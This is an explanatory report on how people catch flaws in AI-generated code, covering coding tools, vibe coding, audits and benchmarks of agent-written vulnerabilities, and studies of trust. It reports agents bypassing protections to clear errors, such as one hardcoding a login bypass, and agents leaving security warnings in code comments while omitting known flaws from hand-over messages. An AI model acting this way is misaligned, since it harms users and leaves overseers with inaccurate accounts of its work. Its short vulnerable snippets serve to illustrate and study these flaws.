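# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Programming: How Novices, Experienced Engineers and Non-Developers Differ in Their Exposure to Flaws in Generated Code

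## Where a person can catch a flaw in AI-written code

In AI-assisted programming, a language model writes some or all of the code. GitHub Copilot, released as a technical preview in June 2021, brought this into programmers' editors as a kind of autocomplete. Five years later, the tools include services that turn a plain-English description into a working website and put it on the internet. Like code written by people, the code these tools produce can contain flaws. Some are plain errors, such as a wrong total, and others are vulnerabilities, which let someone read, change or disrupt what they should not be able to. A flaw reaches users unless a person or a tool catches it first, and the number of chances a person has to catch it depends a good deal on how that person works with the AI.

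### Four ways of working

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh, et al., 2026) sorts AI coding tools into four types: completion inside an editor, editors built around a chat, agents, and browser-based app builders.

With inline completion, the person is still typing the program. Suggested code appears as dimmed text at the cursor, ranging from the rest of the current line to a whole block, and the person presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the person can also accept only the next word or line (*Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*). Each decision concerns a small piece of code, and the surrounding code is already on the screen.

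In a chat, the person describes a change in words and gets code back. In the simplest case, they copy a fragment from the chat window into the project. Inside an editor, the answer usually arrives as a diff, which marks the lines the change adds and removes, and the person clicks Keep or Undo, the two choices in Visual Studio Code's *Inline chat*. In some sessions, according to Visual Studio Code's *Use the Chat view*, the edits are already saved when the person sees them, and Keep only clears the mark showing that they await review. Inline completion and chat tools are both coding assistants, in which the AI writes on request and a person decides what to keep.

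A coding agent takes on a whole task, planning, editing files, running commands and testing its work over many steps with little human input. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in the background on a branch, a line of development separate from the main code. The agent can then open a pull request, a set of changes proposed for review before they join the main codebase. At that point, the person sees a finished proposal and decides whether to merge it.

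Other agents run on the person's own machine, where the person may have to approve single actions along the way. Anthropic, the company behind the agent Claude Code, offers several settings for this:

- In manual mode the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- In accept-edits mode it changes files in the working folder without asking, and the person can read the changes afterwards.
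- In plan mode it normally edits nothing until the person has approved a written plan.
- In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Approving an agent's actions is different from reading its code. Someone who allows an agent to run a command has judged the command safe, but may still not know what is in the file the agent has just written.

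An app builder turns a plain-language description into a hosted application. Replit, one such service, tells customers they need no coding or technical knowledge because its agent writes the code, sets up the database, tests the result and handles deployment. The user looks at the running app, asks for changes and decides when to publish. Lovable, a competing service, lets users publish in two clicks. Its editor has a code tab, but users don't have to open it.

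These forms increasingly overlap. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot has gained an agent mode and that Cursor, which began as a chat-based editor, is now a full agentic environment. Readers can therefore infer little from a product's name about how much its users checked. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, instead grade how people use a tool. Their six levels depend on what the tool may do without permission and what the person must still approve.

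| Level in Jha and colleagues | What the tool does | What the person still approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion, before it goes in |
| 1, guided generation | Writes a fragment in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy the fragment into the project |
| 2, multi-file editing | Proposes edits across the project | Each set of changes, shown as a diff |
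| 3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages | Individual commands or risky steps |
| 4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits the work | The finished result, such as a pull request or a live app |
| 5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance tasks on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

The same agent can operate at level 2 when a person approves each change and at level 4 when it works unattended in the cloud. The move to level 4 matters most for catching flaws because, from that level up, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

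### What "vibe coding" means

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. The post, which Willison (2025) reproduced four days later, describes a way of working that lets one "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy spoke his requests aloud, always clicked "Accept All", no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

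The software developer Simon Willison soon argued that code a person has reviewed, tested and understood is not vibe coding, even if an AI wrote every line. Michels and colleagues adopt this distinction. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, also makes it, and uses "agentic programming" for work in which the person pays attention to the code. Many people no longer observe the distinction. Jha and colleagues, for example, use "vibe coding" for any development in which plain language is the main interface, regardless of how much review takes place.

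In the narrow sense, vibe coding is making software by prompting an AI and judging the result by running it, with little or no reading of the code. This sense is more useful for tracing flaws because it describes what the person does. An expert can work this way as easily as a beginner, and Karpathy is an expert who did.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose someone asks an AI to add an "update my profile" page to a club's website so that members can correct their phone number and home address. When a member presses Save on the form the AI produces, the browser sends the new details and a member number to the server, which overwrites the record stored under that number. The server never checks that the number belongs to the logged-in member, so anyone who knows how to alter the number in the request can rewrite another member's record. This is an access control flaw, a missing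 or faulty check on who may see or change which data. Researchers have observed a session in which a profile-page flaw arose.

A person can first prevent this flaw in the request, by adding a sentence saying that members may change only their own record. But people asking for a feature tend to describe what it should do rather than what it should refuse to do. While building their own prototypes, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) found in *Vibe Coding in Practice* that security was among the requirements most likely to be missing or vague. They suggest having the AI list such requirements before it writes any code. If the tool offers a plan for approval, the person can also catch the omission there, provided the plan is detailed enough to mention permissions.

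The next chance to catch the flaw is when the person decides whether to accept the code. Every line in the diff may be correct, so the reader has to notice that a line that should compare two numbers is missing. A person can press Keep without reading the diff, and even someone who reads it needs some knowledge of what a safe version would look like.

Then somebody tests the page by logging in as a member, changing a phone number and pressing Save. The new number appears, as it should. To expose the flaw, the tester would have to log in as one member and try to change another member's record, which people do only if they already suspect a problem. Automated tests have the same limit, since they check only the behaviour that somebody (or the agent) thought to test. Visual Studio Code's guidance for users is to look at an agent's test results and also run the relevant checks themselves.

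In a team, the change then goes into a pull request, which is the first point at which a second person may see it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule meant to keep that person in the process. If a repository requires approvals, approval from whoever asked Copilot for the change does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. By default, automated workflows on the pull request also wait until a person has looked at the changes and allowed the workflows to run. The approval rule depends on the repository's owners choosing to require approvals, which someone working alone on a hobby project probably hasn't done.

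Deployment, when the change reaches users, is the last point at which a person can catch a flaw. When a user opens Lovable's publish dialog, automatic checks examine the packages the app relies on and its database access rules, including those that limit which rows each user may read or change. These checks could flag the profile flaw if the club's site keeps its permissions in those rules. If the missing comparison belongs in the app's own code, the user has to start more thorough checks separately to look for it. Findings do not block publishing by default. If an app on Lovable's built-in backend has unresolved critical findings, a further dialog offers "Publish anyway" alongside options to review or fix them. Workspace administrators can turn on a stricter rule that blocks publication, and new Enterprise workspaces start with it on. Replit offers an optional deep security scan at the same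 stage.

A non-developer using an app builder usually lacks two of these points, the acceptance of code and the pull request. The builder makes changes without requiring anyone to read them, and opening the code tab does not help someone who cannot read code. There is also normally no colleague to review the changes. Lovable lets only Enterprise workspaces require a second person's approval before publication. The remaining points are the request, the trial run and the publish dialog. The request helps only if the person knows what to ask for, and the trial run only if they think to misuse their own app, so catching flaws depends heavily on the automatic checks.

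### Novices, experienced engineers and non-developers

A novice is learning to program or has little experience with real projects. An experienced engineer has built and maintained software professionally for years. A non-developer has no programming training and uses AI to make software.

Studies define these groups differently, which makes their results hard to compare. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) asked participants to classify themselves. Their professional group includes anyone reporting professional or academic experience of writing, maintaining or reviewing code, with no minimum number of years, so a doctoral student who has written research scripts for a year could belong in it. Self-classification was also unstable, as 25 of 96 participants who answered the question twice, about four weeks apart, changed their answer. Of those 25, 17 moved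 towards the novice group, which was the middle category. Only 46.3% of the non-developers said they never code without AI, so the label evidently covers some people who do a little programming without it.

Years of work, coding skill and security knowledge are separate, so a study that carefully divides participants by one of them can still miss the one that matters. An engineer with fifteen years in computer graphics may never have had to write a permission check for a website. A student who enters security competitions might spot the hole in the profile page at once but be unable to build a system that a team could maintain. To interpret a finding that "experience" did or did not make a difference, readers need to know which of these the researchers asked about.

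### Counting the flaws that get through

A flaw gets past human review either because nobody examines the change that contains it, or because somebody does and misses it. A short formula keeps these two failures apart:

**flaws released = n × f × (1 − r × d)**

Here n is the number of changes and f is the average number of flaws in each, so n × f is the number of flaws created. The review rate, r, is the share of generated changes that someone examines. Clicking "Accept All" does not count as examining a change. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an examination finds a flaw that is present. A reviewer catches a flaw only by both examining the change and finding the flaw, so the share caught is r × d and the share released is 1 − r × d.

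In a hypothetical set of 100 code changes, each change has 0.2 flaws on average, for a total of 20. A careful and knowledgeable person who examines 90% of the changes and finds half of the flaws in them catches 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the total, or 9 flaws, and misses 11. Another person who examines 30% of the changes and finds a tenth of the flaws in them catches 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of the total, or 0.6 flaws on average, and misses 19.4.

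Because r and d multiply, raising one helps little while the other stays low. If the second person read every change but d stayed at 0.1, 18 of the 20 flaws would still get through. Telling people to check more carefully therefore does little for those who would not recognise the flaw. An expert who has stopped looking has an r of zero and catches nothing, however high their d.

The number of flaws released also depends on the number of changes made. If an agent lets the careful person make 300 changes in the time that 100 used to take, and the rate of flaws and the quality of review stay the same, that person releases 33 flaws. That is more than the inattentive person released from 100 changes.

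An automatic check can partly make up for what a person lacks, because it can examine every change. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a scanner catches 40% of the flaws that reach it. If it checked code after the second person's review, it would cut released flaws from 19.4 to about 11.6, close to the careful reader's total without a scanner. This assumes that the scanner is as good at finding the flaws the person missed as at finding any others. If both tend to miss the same kind of flaw, as they plausibly might with missing permission checks, the real gain is smaller.

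The formula also uses averages for r and d that are independent of where the flaws are. People who focus their review on login pages and payment code may do better than it predicts, and people who accept long, complicated changes with little review may do worse. The formula also counts all flaws equally, even though an open database is more serious than a misaligned button.

Exposure therefore depends on what the software holds and who can reach it, as well as on the number of flaws released. Fowler considers vibe-coded software riskier when it is widely used or has access to sensitive information, and recommends vibe coding mainly for disposable programs with a small audience who understand the risks. Replit warns its customers that published projects can be reached from the open internet, and that generated code still needs security review, especially where it handles logins, database queries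 and secrets. The club's profile page could be missing the same line of code whether it holds only nicknames and is shared with six invited friends, or holds the home addresses of two thousand members and is open to the public.

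## What flaws generated code contains, and how far prompts and models change them

How much a reviewer has to catch depends first on f, the number of flaws per change. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022), an often-quoted early study, tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios built around dangerous types of weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot generated were vulnerable. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because Copilot was then an autocomplete tool and the researchers had picked tasks that are easy to get wrong. Agents today deliver whole applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 such applications that were live on the public internet.

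### An audit of 200 live applications

GitHub doesn't label projects as vibe-coded, so the researchers searched for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind, such as a settings folder. They kept projects of a reasonable size that had some documentation and in which an AI had written the first commit (a saved set of changes), more than 85% of all commits and more than 85% of all lines. Many commits carry the agent's signature. The researchers judged the rest by style, taking emoji and very tidy bullet lists as signs of an AI. This method must sometimes misidentify who wrote a commit. The search left 9,041 open-source applications, from which they drew 200 deployed ones at random.

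Two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited each application twice, each time with a different set of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 raw reports, many of them describing the same flaw in different words. An AI model merged the duplicates and removed reports that nobody could act on. An agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw and tried to construct a harmless probe of the live site. Two of the researchers then read the code, examined the site and judged each remaining candidate separately. They counted a vulnerability only if both considered it exploitable.

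After this process, 1,186 vulnerabilities remained, about six per application. They affected 91% of the applications, and the reviewers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity. The flaws were concentrated in broken access control, injection (in which an app treats an outsider's text as a command or as part of a web page) and faulty login checks.

An audit like this can raise false alarms and miss flaws. Deng and colleagues relied on the two human reviewers to guard against false alarms. The reviewers' agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. To check for missed flaws, Deng and colleagues compared the results with a blind audit of 20 repositories. They also ran their procedure on Juice Shop, a practice website deliberately built with flaws, and it found 95.7% of the known ones.

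These checks are good by the standards of the field, but neither is conclusive. Both reviewers worked from the same AI-written report on each candidate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate searches would be. Juice Shop is a public app for security training, and AI models may well have been trained on discussions of its flaws, so the procedure may perform better there than it would on an unfamiliar app. If so, the true number of flaws is higher than 1,186.

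The first version of the paper reported 1,471 vulnerabilities and rated 76.7% of them high or critical. The revision lowered both numbers, but some later work still quotes the first version.

The audit has no data on how skilled the applications' makers were. A repository records who wrote a line but not who read it, so an engineer who studied every diff and then let the agent save the work would pass the 85% test as easily as someone who cannot code. The 91% therefore cannot be used as a figure for non-developers or any other group. It also reflects flaws that remained at release, after any checking the makers did, so it does not measure f directly.

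The audit also does not show how much worse these applications are than ones people write themselves, because nobody put a matched set of human-written applications through the same four audits. Such an intensive search would probably find many flaws in those too. In the first version, 75.5% of the applications had an access control flaw, compared with 3.74% in statistics from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes a widely used list of web security risks, but OWASP's figure comes from different tests of different software.

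### Eight ways the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the faulty code behind each vulnerability, the commits that introduced it and any comments around it, and wrote down why the vulnerability had arisen. They identified eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | How the flaw gets in |
|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that safe software needs but the request never mentioned |
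| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that will do for a demonstration, such as fake encryption |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening or bypassing a protection |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place and omits it in others that need it |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent marks a security step as unfinished, and nobody returns to it before release |
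| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step left to the user, such as keeping a file of secrets out of a public repository |
| Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent builds it |
| Hallucination | The code relies on a function or guarantee that does not exist |

Some of these leave visible marks. In one application the sign-in code, reduced to its essentials, did this:

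```javascript
const user = await findUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: check the password once we store passwords
logIn(user)
```

The second line is a comment, which the computer ignores. The program looks up the account for an email address and logs the visitor in, whatever password they typed. This is a forgotten obligation, and anyone who opened the file and could read English would have a fair chance of spotting it. In another application, the agent could not get the login service to work, so it added a second way to log in, with one email address and password written into the code. This bypass stayed in the application after the error went away.

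Incomplete change propagation is harder to see, because the new code can be perfectly good:

```javascript
app.use("/api/v1", requireKey, newRoutes)
app.post("/extract-frames", extractFrames)
```

The first line protects a new group of addresses by requiring a secret key. The second belongs to an older address that needed the same protection but never received it. The application this example comes from had 11 such addresses. Someone reviewing the change would see a security improvement in the diff but not the unprotected lines, because the agent had not changed them.

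Hidden security rules account for 55.5% of the vulnerabilities, more than the other seven modes together. (In the first version they made up 43.9%, followed by demo-oriented design at 16.1%, function-fix side effects at 14.5% and incomplete change propagation at 12.6%.) The missing permission check on the club's profile page would belong here. So does this fragment, which fetches data from another server and displays it:

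```javascript
const reply = await response.json()
document.write("<pre>" + JSON.stringify(reply) + "</pre>")
```

The result is correct with ordinary data, but if the data contains a script, the browser runs it as though the website's makers had put it there. A safe version would first convert characters such as "<" into harmless text, but it would look the same on the screen for every normal reply. As with the profile page, the program runs without errors because the flaw only affects input that its maker never tries. The maker has no error message to paste back to the AI, and nothing in the original request to compare the result with.

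The causes are less certain than the flaws. The researchers inferred them from the repositories, which usually don't include conversations in which a user demanded something unsafe. There were therefore probably more insecure instructions than the 11 cases in the first version. One of those was a project guide that told the agent to "protect" a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places and is easy to break.

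### What agents leave out when nobody mentions security

Benchmarks isolate f better, since every agent receives the same task and no person edits the result. Wu, Ge and colleagues built the newest one, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each, they removed the code in which it had occurred and asked an agent to write the missing part from a description of what it should do, which never mentioned security. They repeated this at three sizes (a function, a file and a whole source tree), for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on the running program succeeded.

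The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best on security, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, and the other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%.

A quarter is a startlingly low score, but it doesn't measure how much of all agent-written code is secure, because every task was set where a real project had already introduced a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases among the public vulnerabilities they drew on. Some failures also occurred because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the original project's vulnerable code from memory, whereas an agent building a new app has no original to recall.

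The results for each type of flaw are more telling than the overall score. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The defence in these tasks is typically a check that an operation stays within its allotted space. The share was 18.3% for access control, 2.4% for tasks where the program had to refuse to fetch certain addresses on a user's behalf, and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold some of the data it held. Wu and colleagues point out that a memory check is part of writing the code well, so careful code includes it unasked. Who may see what, however, is a decision about how people will use the software, and the agent cannot infer it from the surrounding code. Using a quite different method, Deng and colleagues found the same kind of gap in live applications.

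One attempt shows how little ordinary testing does to reveal security flaws. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports archived data. It wrote 207 lines, checked that the project compiled, and tested its work with 33 checks, fixing a bug with damaged archives along the way. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the ordinary method of reading a data file, which lets a malicious file create objects inside the program. Two other agents used the restricted reader designed to prevent this.

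### Running the failures again

Deng and colleagues used 70 vulnerabilities from their audit to test whether a different prompt or a stronger model would make agents' code safer. For each vulnerability, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, requested the same feature again, and checked whether that flaw or a similar one returned. They did this three times in each of eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline configuration was Claude Code with its default settings, a mid-level Claude model and a request in a non-expert's words. Each of the other seven changed one thing.

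At baseline the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. This is not a general flaw rate, because the experiment used tasks at which an agent had already failed once, and a random sample of programming tasks would include many at which nothing goes wrong. The figure also excludes new flaws, so a run that avoided the original flaw but introduced a different one would count as a success. The experiment is better suited to comparing configurations than to estimating how often generated code is flawed.

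Asking for production-ready code in the prompt lowered the rate to 11.0%. Giving the agent a ready-made set of security instructions did nearly as well, at 11.9%. The first method takes only a few extra words and no knowledge of security, so a non-developer can use it as easily as anyone, but it doesn't show them which flaws remain.

A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues had seen the same effect in their first version, and thought that precise instructions led the agent to follow the specification more literally and use less of its own judgement. This should worry experienced engineers, who are most likely to write such prompts. However, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and made sure they all asked for the same functionality, so the experiment did not cover engineers who use the extra detail to specify who may edit which record. The safest conclusion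 is that technical detail is no substitute for stating the security requirement, and may displace it.

Moving from the mid-level model to the strongest one brought no improvement. The first version, with only 15 targets and 360 runs, had shown a small improvement, from 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 33% with Claude Opus 4.7, but it disappeared when the researchers added targets. In that smaller set, the stronger model did better on rules that the weaker one seemed not to have learned, and worse on targets that encouraged shortcuts. With five targets in each group, this is only a hint, but it would explain why a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

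### Asking for security in so many words

The phrase "ready for production" leaves the agent to work out what is required. In two experiments, Darko Andročec of the University of Zagreb instead added a paragraph of explicit security requirements to the prompt, with results that seem at first to conflict.

The smaller study, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, August 2026), had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, build six small web applications twice, once from a plain prompt and once from the same prompt with the security section added. Andročec examined the programs with scanners and by hand, and confirmed 51 flaws in the plain versions and 24 in the others. All 13 flaws rated high or critical were in the plain versions. The worst allowed anyone to forge a login token and take over any account, and only manual testing exposed it. Some of the difference could be luck,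 because there were only six applications and each version was built once, and Andročec claims only a consistent pattern.

In the larger experiment, from November, Andročec (2026, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*) gave 100 specifications to two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, with and without a fixed security paragraph, which produced 400 applications. The paragraph included instructions to hash passwords, validate input and let users act only on their own resources. With it, scanner findings fell by about 35%, and the drop was similar for both agents. But high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398, although results from the smaller experiment's twelve programs had suggested they would fall to zero.

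The added findings concerned outside packages, the ready-made components that an application installs. High-severity findings about these packages rose from 198 to 344, while those in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. The agents had installed roughly twice as many packages to meet the security requirements, and a scanner that checks every package against a list of known problems will report more when there are more packages. The rate of serious warnings per package did not rise. In the twelve programs, the package check had found nothing in either version, so this side effect could not appear there.

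Many of the new packages were unnecessary. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, a common platform for web servers, described applications with no users or accounts. In the 38 comparisons based on them, the agent still installed a package for logins or sessions 36 times with the security paragraph and 17 times without it. Serious warnings also varied with the choice of package. Among the Node.js applications that were generated with the security paragraph and needed a package for password hashing, sessions or database access, 67 used at least one that installs extra build tools, and all 67 had serious warnings. The 12 that used only simpler equivalents had none. Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards, and 12 applications is a small sample, but naming the preferred packages in the prompt looks like an easy improvement.

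Comparing any of these totals with the audit requires some care, because each study counts something different.

| Study | What counts as one finding | Average per application, no added security request | With security request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, audit | A flaw that two people judged exploitable | 5.9 (original prompts unknown) | Not studied |
| Andročec, 12 programs | A type of weakness in one program, confirmed by hand | 8.5 | 4.0 |
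| Andročec, 400 applications | A scanner report, after merging duplicates and removing likely false alarms | 20.1 | 13.5 |

The 400 applications are not three times as dangerous as the ones Deng and colleagues audited. About half of the scanner findings came from a passive scan, which checks a running site's responses for problems such as missing protective settings. Another 1,471 concerned outside packages, which Deng and colleagues counted only when they could see a way to exploit the problem. Nobody checked whether the larger experiment's scanner findings were exploitable. A scanner can also miss a flaw like the one on the profile page. The 35% reduction is best read as an improvement in routine security practices. The drop from 103 to 54 is more relevant to the effect on serious flaws in the agents' own code, although it too rests on unconfirmed reports.

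Wu and colleagues tested generated code with actual attacks and found that a single sentence asking for secure code had a large effect on three of the four agents. The share of tasks for which GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained about 16 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Even with the reminder, all four failed on more than half of the tasks. The reminder did little to prevent flaws that are avoided by withholding data or refusing certain addresses. In SusVibes, an earlier benchmark, hints about vulnerabilities did not help agents adding features to existing projects, so the benefit evidently varies with the model, the task and the wording.

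### Not told, or not able

A vague reminder may fail because the agent cannot write the safe version, or because it fails to identify which protections the program needs. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tried to separate these causes with a tool that looked up the security requirements that seemed to apply to each task and gave them to the agent before it wrote any code. The tool had not seen the tests. On 59 short Python tasks, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, the number that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46.

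The number of tasks that passed both the functional and the security tests rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. On a second benchmark, of 28 web backends, it rose from 17 to 18 in the main run and fell slightly in two others. This is partly because the stricter code rejected input that the tests expected it to accept. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test tried to register with "pass1". Failures like this come more from the test than from the code, but others were plain errors, such as a check that rejected every valid entry. Farinha also wrote the manual from which the requirements came. The results make it likely that agents often fail because they aren't told what is required. They don't show how much would still go wrong in software that has to work for its users as well as be secure.

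In practice, few people give coding agents instructions about security. Developers can leave standing instructions for an agent in a project file, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 such files in which only 14.8% mentioned security. People who describe a booking page for a hair salon to an app builder are unlikely to mention security more often than developers who took the time to write standing instructions.

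### The code that is already there

Existing code in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks from five established C and C++ projects. Each pair used the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and unsafe in the other. All five agents wrote less secure code in the unsafe version. The share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed the effect too.

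In a second experiment, the agents built 96 new web backends next to unrelated finished ones. Compared with having no finished backends nearby, flawed ones lowered the share of new backends that were both working and secure by only 3.4 points, and sound ones raised it by 4.4. The difference from the first experiment makes sense because the agents could ignore the finished backends but had to study the C and C++ projects to complete them. Someone starting a small app from nothing faces less risk from copied flaws, at least at first, than a team with years of old code.

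Telling the agent to follow the project's existing style, an ordinary request from an engineer, widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning it not to bring in old bugs, or asking generally for secure code, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the web experiment, however, the warning also reduced how much the agents benefited from sound surrounding code. They seemed to rely less on existing code altogether, and did not get better at telling sound examples from faulty ones.

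Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. The test included only code already known to be vulnerable, so it does not measure how often the agents would also report problems in sound code. Still, it shows that the agents had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it when writing the code. Similarly, in the first version of Deng and colleagues' replay, the agent had shown some awareness of the risk in 32% of the runs that brought a flaw back, and it often left a warning in a code comment, which someone who does not read code will never see.

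Such a warning would be better placed in the message an agent writes when it hands over its work, because nearly every user reads at least part of that message. Sun and colleagues checked these messages for the cases where the generated C or C++ code was vulnerable. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of them, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and GPT-6 Astra in none, although GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases when asked to review its code.

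## Whether trust in generated code makes people check it less

People often explain the flaws in AI-assisted software by saying that developers trust the AI and so don't check its code. This explanation combines three claims: that people trust generated code more than it deserves, that people who trust it more check it less, and that less checking lets more flaws through. Each could be true without the others. For example, a person can distrust an AI's code and still paste it in unread because it is late and the program seems to work.

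The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test whether trust is misplaced by comparing what people believe about a piece of code with what is in it. To test whether trust reduces checking, they have to observe people checking, preferably after raising or lowering the trust of a randomly chosen group. To test whether less checking lets more flaws through, they have to count the flaws missed by people who check a lot and by people who check little.

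The effect of checking less on how many flaws people miss needs testing, because its size depends on how often they detect flaws when they do check. Someone who can't recognise a missing permission check is little worse off for not looking for it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists such as Raja Parasuraman studied how people rely on machines in cockpits and control rooms long before language models wrote code. They describe two related problems. Complacency is a failure to monitor, as when the operator of a system that seems to be working stops looking at the instruments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, such as by following a wrong recommendation when a nearby gauge contradicts it. Complacency tends to be worse when the system has long been reliable and the person has other tasks.

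Both conditions are common in AI-assisted programming. The person is usually thinking about the feature they want, or the next one, and the assistant's code usually runs. But a good record of producing working code is a poor guide to security, as the benchmark by Wu and colleagues showed. Someone who judges an agent by whether its programs run would trust it far too much on security, even after watching it closely for months.

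Nehme, Memarian Esfahani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Security-Compliance and Accountability* that labelling generated code as security-compliant would lead developers to verify it less, and that reminding developers of their accountability would counteract this. Both ideas are only theoretical so far, and they propose an experiment with an AI coding assistant to test them.

### Confidence and security in an early experiment

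The best-known evidence of misplaced trust comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people short programming tasks, randomly assigning 33 to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally, so the results are mostly about novices. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text participants typed into a side window, from which they copied what they wanted into their own program. Both groups could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems concerned security.

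| Task | Fully secure, with AI | Fully secure, without AI | A mistake common in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | Using a trivial cipher |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Using an unsafe source of random numbers |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | Ignoring links that lead out of the folder |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | Pasting a user's text straight into the database command |
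| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | Letting a number exceed the space reserved for it |

The group without AI did better on the first four tasks, and results were mixed on the fifth. The assistant often answered requests for C with JavaScript or Go, and some participants avoided security mistakes by solving an easier version of the problem. Perry and colleagues discarded a sixth task because it turned out to be too vague.

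Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points, so the individual figures are imprecise. Some simple comparisons were statistically significant, including the larger share of insecure encryption answers in the AI group. But when the researchers adjusted for programming experience, student status and security courses, the effect of having AI was not significant for any single task after correction for multiple tests. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

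Perry and colleagues also report the database task inconsistently. They write that 7% of the group without AI (one person) left the database open to injection, but their table of results shows 21% (three people). If 21% is correct, the difference from the AI group's 36% could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people wrote only C, found a small effect of about 10% more security bugs with an assistant, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). AI probably made the code in Perry and colleagues' study less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's frequent citation would suggest.

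The gap in confidence is more consistent. On every task, the AI group on average rated its answers as more secure than the other group did. For example, among people who gave insecure answers to the encryption task, those with AI rated their answers' security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

Within the AI group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones. On the file task, their average trust in its ability to write secure code was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for the insecure group. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. The averages for secure answers come from only four people on the file task and one on the signing task.

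The link between distrust and safer code is also only a correlation. Nobody assigned participants to trust the assistant more or less, and the survey asked about trust after they had finished. Someone who already knows how to handle file paths will write a safer answer and see what is wrong with the assistant's, so knowledge could explain both the safety and the distrust. Copying rates fit this explanation. On the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs into their editor, while those with experience copied 9.2%. On the database task the shares were 25.3% and 6.7%, but on the signing task they were nearly equal.

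How much people check generated code could also affect how much they trust it. Perry and colleagues compared the final answers with the assistant's output and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Someone who has just had to repair a suggestion has good reason to trust the next one less.

The experiment also did not measure how much people checked, and some clearly did. One participant asked for code to sign a message and got a version that lacked an import. The participant worked out from the error messages what was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the answer when it passed. The signature still relied on unsafe random numbers, which the tests missed because they covered only whether signing worked. Testing the club's profile page by changing one's own phone number has the same problem.

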